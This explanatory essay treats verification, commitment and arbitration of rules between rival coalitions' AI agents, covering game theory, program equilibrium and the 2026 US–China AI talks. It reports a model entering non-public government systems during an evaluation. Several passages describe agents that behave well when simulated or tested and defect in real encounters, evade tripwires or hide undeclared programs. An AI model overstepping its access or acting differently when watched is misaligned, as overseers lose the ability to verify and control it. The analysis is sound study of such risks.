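# Shared rules between hostile coalitions' AI systems: verification, commitment and arbitration

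## The problem: two sides' AI agents and no common authority

Rival states have long made rules with each other. In 1972, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships should manoeuvre when they met at sea. Similar rules are now needed for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves over many steps, through software tools or machines such as ships. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person, an organisation or a state. When two coalitions (groups of states or organisations that each act as one side) both use agents, those agents meet in shared waters, on networks, in markets and in crises, and they often act faster than their principals can consult. Both coalitions may want common rules for these encounters, but no court or government has authority over them, and neither will accept the other enforcing the rules.

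### Two rules for a strait

Suppose coalitions A and B lie on opposite shores of a strait, where each runs autonomous ships. Each also runs software agents that buy electricity, maintain equipment and look for intruders, on networks connected to the other side's. After some near misses, the coalitions agree on two rules.

- Rule 1: ships of A and ships of B keep at least 2 km apart.
- Rule 2: no agent probes the controls of the other side's power grid. Probing means sending those systems anything in order to learn how they respond or where they are weak.

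Anyone with radar can check whether ships comply with Rule 1. Both sides measure the distance between ships from shore stations, satellites and the ships themselves. A and B can still dispute who closed the gap or whether an engine had failed, but they will seldom dispute whether two ships came within 2 km of each other.

There is nothing comparable to look at for Rule 2. A probe may be a few messages sent through a rented server in a country outside both coalitions. B's grid operators may not notice it for months, or ever. If they do, they will have trouble telling A's agent from a criminal's, or from one run by a third state that wants A blamed. If A is innocent, it has no good way to prove that. B could settle the matter by reading complete records of what A's agents did, but those records would also reveal how A defends its own networks, so any inspection has to work without revealing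 A's secrets.

An agent can also break a rule that its principal meant to keep. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia and the United States are allies, but if the same thing happened between A and B, the side whose system was entered could mistake it for the start of an attack.

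### Why a promise is not enough

In a simple model of Rule 2, each coalition chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the rule (cooperate) or break it in secret (defect). If only one side defects, it gets 5, because it learns how to black out its rival while its own grid stays safe, and the other side gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each side holds the other's grid at risk and gets 1. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

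| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting, whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

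Trusting B does not give A a reason to cooperate. Suppose A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *q*. A then gets 3*q* on average by cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, so A's incentive to defect grows as its trust in B increases.

Unlike a promise made beforehand, a binding rule changes the payoffs. Suppose a side that defects suffers a loss *F* if the breach is detected and proved, which happens with probability *d*. Defecting against a side that cooperates then brings 5 − *dF* on average, so cooperating is the better choice once *dF* exceeds 2. (Against a side that defects, *dF* only has to exceed 1.) For Rule 1, *d* is close to 1, so a loss slightly above 2 is enough. For Rule 2, if only one probe in twenty is detected and proved, the loss must exceed 40, eight times the most that a side can win in the whole game. A penalty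 that large is hard to make credible, and because the evidence about probes is so poor, it would sometimes fall on a side that had done nothing.

Assuming a single round is pessimistic, because A and B will share the strait for years and each can respond to a breach by ending its own restraint. That gives both a reason to comply, but only where the other side would discover a breach, which again favours Rule 1.

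### Why the two sides may fail to reach a deal

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes the choices as given, but real coalitions can bargain. Since both lose something by fighting, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon started from this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked what could stop two rational states from finding that settlement. Two of his answers, private information and the inability to commit, have become standard.

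In an invented example, the main channel of the strait is worth 100 a year. If A and B fought over it, A would have a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 in ships and trade. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a fight.

Private information can close that gap. Say A's ships coordinate in groups far better than B realises, and B puts A's chance of winning at 30%. B now values a fight at 70 − 10 = 60 and will not settle for less. A will not settle for less than 50, so together they demand 110 out of 100. A could tell B about its ships, but A would have reason to make the same claim if its ships were poor, so B discounts it. A could also demonstrate what its ships can do, but then B would start work on countermeasures. Fearon argues that states have an incentive to misrepresent what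 they know, so talking does not by itself remove the disagreement.

The inability to commit can cause a fight even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Robert Powell developed this case in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose A and B plan for ten years, over which the channel is worth 1,000 in total. The winner of a fight keeps the channel for the remaining time. Both know that A will have a new fleet next year, which will raise its chance of winning from 60% to 90%. Splitting the channel 60 to 40 throughout would give A 600 and B 400. A fight today is worth 590 to A and 390 to B, so both prefer the split.

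Once the fleet arrives, A can expect 800 from fighting (90% of the remaining 900, less the cost of 10), against 540 from keeping to the split. A will then demand at least 800 and leave B at most 100. Even if A handed over the entire channel for the first year, B would get no more than 200 in total, compared with 390 from fighting at once. So B attacks now, and a deal that both sides preferred fails because A could not bind itself to honour it later. In Powell's analysis, this happens when power shifts so far and so fast that no concession available today can make up for it. He also argued that Fearon's third explanation, disputes over things that nobody can divide, is a commitment problem too.

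AI agents seem likely to make both difficulties worse. It is hard to judge from outside what an agent can do, and a coalition can replace an agent overnight after its rival has examined it. A fleet is easier to monitor because it takes years to build and satellites can watch the shipyard.

### Four jobs

People who call for an "AI treaty" often have four different jobs in mind at once. A single incident can illustrate all four. Suppose that one night a ship from side A passes 1.4 km from a ship from side B.

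Someone must first write the rule. "Keep 2 km apart" leaves open whether an underwater drone counts as a ship and whether a ship that has lost its steering is in breach.

Verification means finding out whether the other side keeps a rule without taking its word for it. In this case, B has a radar track that shows 1.4 km. Under Rule 2, B might have only a log with a suspicious entry.

A says that B's ship turned towards A's ship, and B denies it. The radar track does not show who was at fault. Arbitration is a decision on such a dispute by a body that both sides agreed in advance to accept.

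If the arbitrator finds against A, the ruling still has to be enforced. Enforcement means anything that makes a breach impossible or penalizes the side that commits it. For example, B might close a port to A's ships for a month, or A might forfeit a deposit.

Existing institutions often divide these jobs. Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report what they find at nuclear sites, and the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state has failed to comply. The Board reports non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions if its members agree. The cases of Iran and North Korea show that the later steps can stall even when inspectors do their part well. Doing one job well does not make up for leaving another undone. If nobody enforces the rules, good radar only produces an accurate record of breaches. Heavy penalties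 deter little without verification, and they may punish the wrong side.

### What "enforced by neither side" can mean

A and B want rules that neither enforces alone. Three arrangements fit this description, and they differ in whom the parties have to trust.

A rule is self-enforcing if, without any enforcer, each side does best by keeping it as long as the other does. Rule 1 comes close, because if B's ships start to crowd A's, A's ships stop giving way and both sides lose. With machines, each side's program can also read the other's before acting and cooperate only if the other will cooperate in return (a "program equilibrium"). Self-enforcing rules don't require either side to trust an outsider, but each side has to see what the other is doing or what the other's program is going to do.

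Under joint operation, A and B run the machinery together. For example, they might staff a traffic station in the strait that clears a ship to pass only when officers from both coalitions approve. Neither can cheat through the station without the other's officers noticing. But either can halt it, and in a crisis one of them may want to.

A neutral state or organisation could run the station instead, hold deposits from both coalitions and pay them out according to the arbitrator's decisions. It would need enough power over A and B to penalise them heavily, and that power would also make it worth bribing, hacking or threatening. There may be no outsider strong enough to penalise the largest coalitions.

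An actual arrangement can mix these. A self-enforcing rule on distance might sit beside a neutral arbitrator for collisions.

### Who the adversary is

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Much computer security assumes the attacker is a criminal with limited money who is outside the building. Here the adversary is the other party to the agreement, a state or group of states with a budget in the billions and years to prepare.

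Such a state controls its own territory, so it decides which buildings inspectors may enter and can run a second set of agents in an undeclared data centre. It owns the chips on which its agents run, and can open them in a laboratory, extract their keys and make the chips report false results. It may also control the factory that made them. Its staff work under its laws, so it can order engineers to lie to inspectors and imprison any who tell the truth. It can place its own people in a neutral body, or recruit someone there who has debts. It can also follow the rule for years and then break it when that matters.

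The adversary also has limits, without which no arrangement would be worth designing. It does not control the other coalition's territory, satellites or equipment. Large data centres draw a lot of power and give off heat, so hiding them takes effort. The adversary also weighs whether cheating is worthwhile, so an imperfect safeguard can still be useful if it makes cheating slow, expensive or likely to be discovered. Each coalition is the adversary in the other's plans, so any method A accepts for inspecting B must be one A can tolerate when B inspects A.

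### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The closest real counterparts to A and B are the United States and China. They made their first notable rule on AI and weapons in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had until then resisted such a public declaration, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports.

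Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though China's one-page statement gave few details (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement" and argues for regular talks.

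Even the first job, writing the rules, is only partly done. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two governments' official wordings side by side, and they name the subject differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The White House maintains that the two leaders agreed on the new term, and the difference may only reflect Donald Trump's taste in words. But it would matter in a dispute over which systems the channel covers.

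Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident either. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents that amount to national security threats. EconoTimes found that by 17 November neither government had made public who would staff the channel, what would trigger a report or how the recipient should respond. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

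The American plans for November were more specific. In a speech on the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That account mentions no exchange of testing methods or threshold for the incident channel.

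The main result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment in three ways. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a patrol boat that changes course, but the other two would leave out nearly everything that happens in a strait on an ordinary day. None of them defines involvement, so an officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds could count as involved.

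China's public position is compatible with this but vaguer. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, reported that Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control" and that the governments had released no joint text on the subject. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

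None of these reports describes any verification. The incident channel is designed to rely on the sender's word. If A calls to say that one of its agents probed B's grid by accident, B learns only what A chooses to tell it. That can still be valuable, because a prompt call may keep an accident from turning into a fight, and it partly eases the problem of private information. But the channel cannot show that a side has nothing to report when it has not called. The dialogue could eventually produce methods of checking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hold up even those.

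Politics also limits who could enforce shared rules. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position seems to rule out a strong third-party enforcer for now. According to Faisal, Trump himself spoke in November of "joint guardrails, the two of us".

The commitment on human control is also the hardest of these steps to verify. It resembles Rule 2 much more than Rule 1. A satellite can show that a missile left its launcher, but not whether an officer or a program gave the order. To find that out, an inspector would need records from inside the other side's command system, which are among its most closely guarded secrets, and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

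## Programs that read each other before acting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Rule 2, each coalition chooses without knowing what the other will do, and both defect. But AI agents are software, which can read other software. If A's agent can inspect the program that will act for B, A can make its own restraint depend on what that program does. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that this allows two selfish players to cooperate in a single round without a court or outside penalty. Their results assume that each side sees the other's real program and can understand it, which rivals would find hard to arrange.

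### The program game

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its standard form. It uses the fact that a program is both a list of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz builds on an ordinary game to make a new one in which each player submits a program. That program receives the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect.

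If A submits program *p* and B submits program *r*, A's move is *p*(*r*), the move *p* makes after reading *r*, and B's move is *r*(*p*). The two moves earn the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 or 0). *p* and *r* form a program equilibrium if neither side could earn more by changing only its own program. Both programs also have to finish running, whatever they read. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a programming language without loops.

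Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this game. If B submits a program that ignores its input and defects, A does best by defecting too. Letting the programs read each other adds equilibria, and researchers have found three main ways to construct one in which both sides cooperate.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program has one line: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect.

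Suppose A and B both submit a program that cooperates if the other side's program has the same text and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 3. If B submits a different program, A's program defects, and B gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. Cooperation is stable in a single round, even though each side cares only about its own payoff.

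The program is fragile because it compares only the text of the two programs, not what they do. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a programmer who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". This program follows the same rule as the original but would defect against it, and so would a version with one extra space. Two coalitions that are already negotiating could avoid this by printing the exact text in an annex to their agreement. They would then have to run identical software on different ships with different sensors, and install every update at the same moment, because both programs would defect whenever their texts differed.

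Looser comparisons between programs are easy to exploit. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament in about 2014 in which many entries looked for a particular word in the opponent's code and took it as a sign that the opponent would cooperate. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program tests what the other program does. One version searches for a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, the other one will too", and cooperates if it finds one. When such a program meets a copy of itself, both halves of the statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial. Extra spaces or reordered lines make the proof a little longer without changing the result. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced this program in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

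An older and more surprising version leaves out the "if" and searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), Mihály Bárász and colleagues first published this version in 2014, based on an unpublished idea. Critch later named it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects.

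Two copies of DUPOC also cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one would expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect by default. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem is about what a formal proof system can prove about its own proofs. A system that could prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every statement P would prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can. Löb found that the system can prove this only for statements P that it can prove outright. So to show that P has a proof, it is enough to prove within the system that if P has a proof, then P is true.

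For the two copies of DUPOC, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A's program can then find a proof that B's program cooperates, so A's program cooperates. B's program cooperates for the same reason.
3. P is therefore true. Steps 1 and 2 have proved that if P has a proof, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

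The theorem has a short proof. Assume the system can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. Gödel's methods allow us to construct a sentence L equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, and so can prove that L has one. Combined with L, this gives a proof of P, so by the assumption P is true. We have now shown that if L has a proof, P is true. This is equivalent to L, so the reasoning is itself a proof of L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

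No computer can search through every possible proof, so a working program has to limit the length of the proofs it checks. Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem still holds with such a limit. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that the two programs still cooperate if both their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The search would still take far too long in practice, so researchers work out what these programs do by reasoning about them rather than running them.

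It also matters which move the program makes when it finds no proof, and cooperating is a poor default against a rival's program. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds proof of defection (CUPOD) defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* explains that the Löb argument works just as well with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so both copies find a proof of defection. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this as a conjecture, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since proved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In the proof system that they specify, exchanging the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD,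 so the two programs must make opposite moves, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program can also find out what the other does by running it. But if A's program and B's program each run the other and copy the result, each run starts another and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives an easy fix. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates without running the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move.

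If both sides submit this program, A's copy will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on. Each run has a chance *e* of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after an average of 1/*e* runs (counting the first). The innermost run cooperates and each run above it copies the one it simulated, so both sides always cooperate.

Suppose B submits a program that always defects. With probability *e*, A's program cooperates and B gets 5. Otherwise A's program simulates B's, finds that it defects, and defects too, so B gets 1. B's average payoff is 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*.

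| Chance *e* of cooperating outright | Average number of runs between two copies | Average payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.80 |

B can also try something less blatant and cooperate with probability *q*, drawn afresh every time its program runs. A's program then cooperates with probability *c* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. What B's program does in the simulation has no bearing on what it does in the real encounter, so B's average payoff is

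3*qc* + 5(1 − *q*)*c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c* − *q* − *qc*.

If B always cooperates, *q* and *c* are both 1 and B gets 3. To see whether B can beat that, replace *c* by its value. The payoff becomes 1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*². This curve bends downwards, and its slope at *q* = 1 is 1 − 3*e*. As long as *e* is at most 1/3, the payoff rises all the way to *q* = 1 and B does best by always cooperating. Above 1/3, B gains by defecting occasionally. With *e* = 0.4, for example, a constant defector gets only 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. (The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld gives it as 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4.)

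A small *e* limits what a defector can gain, but the programs take longer to reach a decision. Two ships approaching head-on at 20 knots each close the gap by about 20 metres a second. If one run of an agent takes a second and *e* is 0.05, the ships come 400 metres closer on average while the programs work out that both will cooperate, and about one encounter in twenty needs 60 runs or more. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that software could recognise the pattern and skip most of these runs.

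A and B don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld proved that the simulating program and both of the proof-searching programs all cooperate with one another. Suppose DUPOC faces the simulating program. If DUPOC found a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DUPOC would cooperate. The simulating program would then cooperate too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The only exception is the program that looks for an exact copy of itself. This may be the most useful result in the theory for two coalitions whose engineers never talk to each other.

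With three coalitions, each program may have to simulate two others. If a run does so with probability 1 − *e*, it starts 2 − 2*e* new runs on average. That is more than one whenever *e* is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. The sequence fixes in advance how deep the simulations go, and each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so that they stop sooner. The coalitions would need a source of random numbers that none of them could manipulate.

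### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can achieve. If a player responds as well as it can, the others cannot push its payoff below a certain minimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, since a player can always defect. He proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach with some combination of (possibly random) moves and that give each player at least its minimum. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems, and similar ones hold for repeated games.

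The proof extends the program that looks for a copy of itself. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If the other programs match, the program plays its part. If one player has submitted something else, it carries out the punishment for that player.

This makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many worse deals possible. Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. If A is the side that cooperates 60% of the time, it gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 1. If A cooperated only a third of the time, it would get 4.33 and B would get 1, the same as with no agreement. In the strait, the first deal would let A's agents probe B's grid four times in ten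 while B's agents never probed A's.

The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria A and B will reach. If each side submits a text that favours itself, the texts differ and both sides defect. Reading each other's programs can make a deal hold once the two sides have agreed on one, but they still face the bargaining problem that Fearon described.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

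Until recently, nearly all the programs in this literature were a few lines long and written by theorists. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. A model was given the code of one strategy and had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep models from relying on names and comments, some versions of the code had comments and class names removed, and others had every name replaced with a random string. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when comments and class names were removed and 84.2% when all names were replaced. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and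 current ones would probably score higher.

Cooperation can be the better choice even when programs sometimes misread each other. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates whenever a language model judges that B's program will, and the judgement is right 88% of the time. B then gets an average of 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 if it cooperates and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 if it defects. With these payoffs, B does better by cooperating as long as the model is right more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. But the library's strategies were not written to fool a reader. A hostile coalition would write code that looks cooperative and is not, and the model's accuracy on ordinary code is weak evidence of how well it would judge such code.

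In the writing test, two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each program received the other's code as input. After each match, the agents could study their opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers ran ten matches in this way, then repeated the whole series so that there were ten in total. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran the same experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid can collect coins of their own colour or take the other's at that player's expense.

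The deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderate amounts to the others. The researchers then used the average scores in a model of evolution, in which types that score above average become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

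These results are limited evidence for program equilibrium because much of the cooperation could have come from repetition, which does little for Rule 2. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only a record of earlier rounds, not the opponent's code.

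### Seeing only part of the other program

Real rivals would know something about each other's agents, but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues are the first to study this kind of partial knowledge with programs that search for proofs. They began with full transparency and a set of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and several that simulate the opponent against simple test programs. They then determined the outcome for every pairing. Language models wrote most of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the code runs to about 159,000 lines. Two of the outcomes depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be, so the researchers worked through both possible answers.

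With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the researchers found three groups of equilibria. In one group both sides always cooperate, in another they always defect, and in the third they cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both sides play DUPOC at least one time in nine. The researchers also let populations of programs evolve from random starting mixtures. Under full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation. With the other answer to the open question, 95.9% of populations did.

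Under partial transparency, a program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of seeing the opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with make up a large enough share of the total probability. The researchers call the required share "caution". They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

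Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information was about the programs' text. At a caution of 1, where a program requires certainty, only full transparency worked. With the other answer to the open question, high transparency still brought full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

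The numbers come from eight toy programs and would not carry over to A and B, but the link between caution and transparency probably would. A coalition that expects the worst of its rival will set its caution high and then need to see nearly everything.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on their particular set of programs. Suppose each side can always replace its program with one that makes a different move in the actual encounter but looks the same to the other side. Then program equilibria in which neither side randomises over programs lead to the same outcomes as the pure-strategy equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Information about a program supports cooperation only if it reveals a change in what the program will do in the actual encounter. Test results may not reveal this, because a program that can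 recognise a test can behave well during it and differently elsewhere.

### What A and B could use in the strait

Rule 1 suits these methods best. The software that decides when a ship gives way can be short and readable, and it contains few secrets. A and B could publish it, so that each side would know how the other's ships would turn. Radar would soon show if a ship departed from its published program. Since radar already makes Rule 1 fairly easy to keep, the gain would mostly be speed and fewer misunderstandings.

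Under Rule 2, B would need to know that nothing in A's agent will ever lead it to probe the grid. The agent's behaviour comes from a neural network with billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". Proofs don't solve this problem for now. Cooper and colleagues expect that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible.

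Simulation works even on programs that nobody understands, which Cooper and colleagues consider its main practical advantage. But B needs a copy of A's agent to simulate it, and B could search that copy for weaknesses or use it for its own purposes. The method also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. If A's agent can tell the two apart, it can cooperate whenever B simulates it and defect in the real encounter. B's program would then cooperate every time, and A would receive a payoff of 5.

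Lin and colleagues propose that language models write an agent's policy as ordinary code that other models can read. They tested this on simple coordination games and on a task in which agents gather food on a grid. A and B might apply the idea to a small part of each agent, such as a readable filter that blocks all traffic to the other side's power grid. B could inspect the filter without seeing the rest of A's agent. For that agent, B would then only have to verify that all traffic passes through the filter. The inspection would not cover agents that A has not declared.

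The theory assumes that the program A shows B is the one A runs. If A runs a different one, even a complete understanding of the program shown helps B little. Between rivals, someone has to verify the match by checking the chips and data centres involved. If those checks fail, A can make the kind of undetectable replacement that brings back mutual defection.

Finally, each side has to be willing to show its program. Filan asked why trading firms don't use mutual transparency, since their programs already play games against each other for large sums. Oesterheld answered that the firms don't want competitors to know how their trading bots work, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. A and B do have something to gain together, but if B could read the agents that guard A's grid, it would learn where that grid is weak.

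## Commitments that bind, and threats that use the same tools

A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect it to hold, usually because breaking it has become impossible or would leave the committed side worse off than keeping it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in the 1950s. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A coalition can also benefit from giving up an option, because doing so can make either a promise or a threat believable.

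### Six ways an AI system might bind itself

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the methods that advanced AI systems could use to make commitments where there is no authority above them. Each method has a serious weakness.

The first is transparent design, which program equilibrium relies on. Current neural networks are too opaque for this, and even a perfectly readable agent could have changed something in its surroundings before B inspected it, for example by leaving a second program on a rented server.

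A and B could instead jointly build a central verifier, a far more capable system that judges whether each agent's promises are sincere. But the verifier could eventually require more resources than the cooperation is worth. Leskelä points out that nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a map of its neural connections, and that researchers mostly fail even with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A verifier might have to be enormously larger than the agents it examines and keep growing as they do.

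Networks of partial trust would require fewer resources. A neutral country might understand A's agents because its own agents share many components with them, and B's agents because it has dealt with them for a long time. It could then vouch for each side to the other. But such links mostly arise by historical chance, and two hostile coalitions probably have few of them.

Simple automatic devices, such as tripwires, avoid the problem of reading a mind because anyone can see what they will do. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch nuclear missiles in response to sensor readings, with hardly any human involvement. Such devices are inflexible and cannot encode a complicated agreement. The agent that sets one up may also find a way around it.

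A principal can also delegate to someone with different goals. If a manager's only task is to keep a company in the market, the manager will fight a new competitor even when that lowers profits, so a potential competitor may stay away. This works only if the potential competitor believes that the owners cannot change the manager's instructions, so the owners still need a way to commit.

Finally, reputation gives a party something to lose by cheating. But a patient cheat will stay honest while the stakes are low and wait until the gain from cheating is worth the damage to its reputation. If cheating would eliminate the rival, there may be no later dealings in which reputation matters.

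### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A would be foolish to bind itself to Rule 2 unconditionally, since B could then probe A's grid at no risk. A would rather commit to keeping the rule on condition that B is bound to keep it too. But conditional commitments can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

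Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A picks an available device *a*, and B picks an available device *b*. A response function *R* assigns exactly one pair of moves, *R*(*a*, *b*), to every pair of devices, so contradictions cannot arise. Each side receives the payoff that those moves earn in the original game, and a pair of devices is an equilibrium if neither side could gain by switching its own device. Tennenholtz's programs are one kind of device.

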